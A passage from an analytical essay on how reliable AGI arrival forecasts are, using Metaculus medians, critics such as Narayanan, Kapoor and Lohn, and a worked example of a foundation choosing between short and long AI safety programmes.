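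If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the Metaculus date could be exactly correct and still not help anyone. They made a similar point in 2024 about another Metaculus question, which asked whether machines would reach "parity" with human intelligence before 2040. More than 1,300 forecasters put the probability at 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast, but machines only had to do well on graduate exams to meet the question's criteria, and they didn't think exam results could even show whether AI will replace workers.

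*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* accepts part of this criticism. A system that beats people in 80% of fields might be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20% are. But the RAND paper maintains that "all tasks at expert level" is a coherent definition, even if progress towards it is hard to read.

A forecast that doesn't define AGI is even harder to judge than one on Metaculus, where a forecaster can at least be shown to be wrong. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, published in October, ended its list of predictions for the next 12 months with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be scored?"), noted that the report gives no definition of AGI. Benaich graded his ten predictions from the previous year (two right, five partly right and three wrong), but he will struggle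 to grade this one.

The record of older AGI forecasts is also poor. RAND cites a study of 95 predictions about AI, which found that experts' dates looked just like those of non-experts and those of past predictions that had failed. People tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they were asked, although the data were limited. Metaculus users, by contrast, have shortened their median for general AI from about 35 years away in early 2022 to less than three and a half years away now.

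A commenter in the forum thread *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice* wrote that nobody had shown crowd forecasts to have "any kind of validity" over such long periods. That criticism is still fair for the later dates in the distribution. In Tetlock's early research, which Sempere quotes, experts' political forecasts were close to chance about five years ahead. April 2030 is within about five years, but Metaculus users give roughly a quarter of their probability to dates after late 2036.

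In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Andrew Lohn (2026) of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology objects to using a single probability. Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die with three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. The known star justifies 1/6 confidence in rolling a star. If all the hidden sides had stars, the chance would be 4/6. Someone who had to give one probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star, but that figure wouldn't show how much they don't know.

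Lohn proposes that experts give three numbers that add up to one: how far the evidence supports the event, how far it supports the opposite, and how much is ignorance. An expert who gives 0.25, 0.75 and 0 has strong evidence, mostly against the event, while one who gives 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996 knows almost nothing, but both would say 25% if asked for a single probability.

This distinction matters for AGI dates because people can become less ignorant before the event. The chance that a fair coin lands heads stays at 50% until it lands, but one good experiment could greatly change a 50% forecast of AGI by 2030. Alexander suggests in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that a clever enough predictor could know nearly everything there is to know about such a question, but not about the result of a sports match.

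### Replies to the critics

People who refuse to state a probability usually act on one anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restrictions on AI development and say that such policies would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader commenting on their essay asked how they could know this if the risk is so hard to estimate, and whether policies shouldn't also work well if the risk turns out to be high. When people state their probabilities, others can find and debate this sort of tension. That justifies asking for probabilities, but writing down a guess doesn't make it more accurate or give citizens the reasons that Narayanan and Kapoor think citizens are owed.

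AGI dates have an advantage over extinction forecasts because they depend on nearer events that resolve. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this kind of forecasting, and think a good record on AI milestones is some evidence of skill on later ones. Todd found that most groups have so far expected slower progress than occurred. Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where methods that work well elsewhere seem to fail.

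But getting from milestones to a date takes an extra assumption. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher AI test scores than people who expected it later. It also points out that someone can expect high scores and still expect AGI late, because they don't think the tests measure progress towards it. Whether they do is a major difference between Lifland and Mechanize, the company Barnett co-founded. Nearer questions can therefore support the rough range, mainly by making very late dates harder to defend, but they can't show that the median should be 2030 rather than 2034.

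The third reply is that a wide distribution is still informative. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argues that the evidence can't settle when AI will transform the world, so nobody should be sure. According to *Monday AI Radar 18*, his 80% range runs from three years to 100. Even a range this wide contradicts anyone who is certain either that AGI will arrive by 2028 or that it won't arrive in the next 20 years.

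Metaculus' range has been steadier than its median. In December 2024, its median date for general AI was January 2032, and the middle half of the forecast ran from July 2027 to April 2043. Four later readings, up to autumn 2026, gave medians between 2030 and 2033, and the middle half of all five forecasts included every date from March 2029 to October 2036. This consistency is decent support for the rough range, though a crowd can be consistently wrong. The LEAP experts' median, which uses a different definition of AGI, is 2050, well outside that range.

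None of the three replies defends the exact median.

### A funder with two programmes

Suppose a foundation has to choose in January 2027 between two AI safety programmes that cost the same in total. The first lasts three years, tests safety methods on current models and publishes results as it goes, so it is worth 1 unit whenever AGI arrives. The second lasts 15 years and trains a new generation of researchers. It is worth nothing if AGI arrives by the end of 2030, and v units on average if AGI arrives later. If p is the probability of AGI by the end of 2030, then:

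value of the short programme = 1

value of the long programme = v × (1 − p)

the choice flips at p = 1 − 1/v

Assuming the probability within each quarter of Metaculus' distribution is spread evenly, p was about 52% in February 2025, fell to 37% by October 2025, and is now back to about 52%.

| Value of the long programme if AGI comes after 2030 | Choice flips at | Choice when p is 37% | Choice when p is 52% |
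|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | short | short |
| 2 | 50% | long | short |
| 3 | 67% | long | long |
| 5 | 80% | long | long |

The swings of 2025 and 2026 would have changed the decision only if v was between about 1.6 and 2.1. Even then, the wrong choice would have lost only a modest share of the possible value. With v at 2, the long programme is worth 1.26 when p is 37% and 0.96 when p is 52%, compared with 1 for the short programme. A foundation would therefore lose about a fifth of the possible value by choosing the short programme at 37%, and 4% by choosing the long one at 52%.

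The 2022 swing would have mattered to more funders. The median for general AI moved from 2057 to 2031 in about a year. If p rose from 10% to just under 50%, the choice would have changed for any v between about 1.1 and 1.9. A foundation with v at 1.5 would have switched to short programmes then and had no reason to switch back at any later reading.

The foundation's choice of forecast also matters a lot. The LEAP experts gave only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, so a foundation that trusted them would choose the long programme whenever v was above 1.25. Their definition of AGI is different, but the foundation would have to decide which definition suits its work anyway.

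The weak point in this calculation is v, because the long programme doesn't finish until the end of 2041. A smooth curve fitted to Metaculus' forecast from autumn 2026 gives about a 16% chance that AGI arrives after 2041, which is a third of the chance that it arrives after 2030. If an unfinished programme is worth nothing, the finished one has to be worth about six times as much as the short programme for v to reach 2. If an unfinished programme is worth as much as the short one, the finished one has to be worth four times as much.

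Such multiples aren't absurd. Ord argues that slow, cumulative work often has more leverage if AI arrives late, which makes up for the risk that it won't be finished in time. He is also considering what a whole community should fund, and its foundations can back different programmes. A single foundation can also split its money, which is better than choosing one programme if the first million dollars spent on each does more good than the tenth.

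It could also fund the long programme for three years and then review it. By January 2030 it will know whether AGI has arrived in that time, an outcome to which Metaculus users now give a probability of nearly one half.
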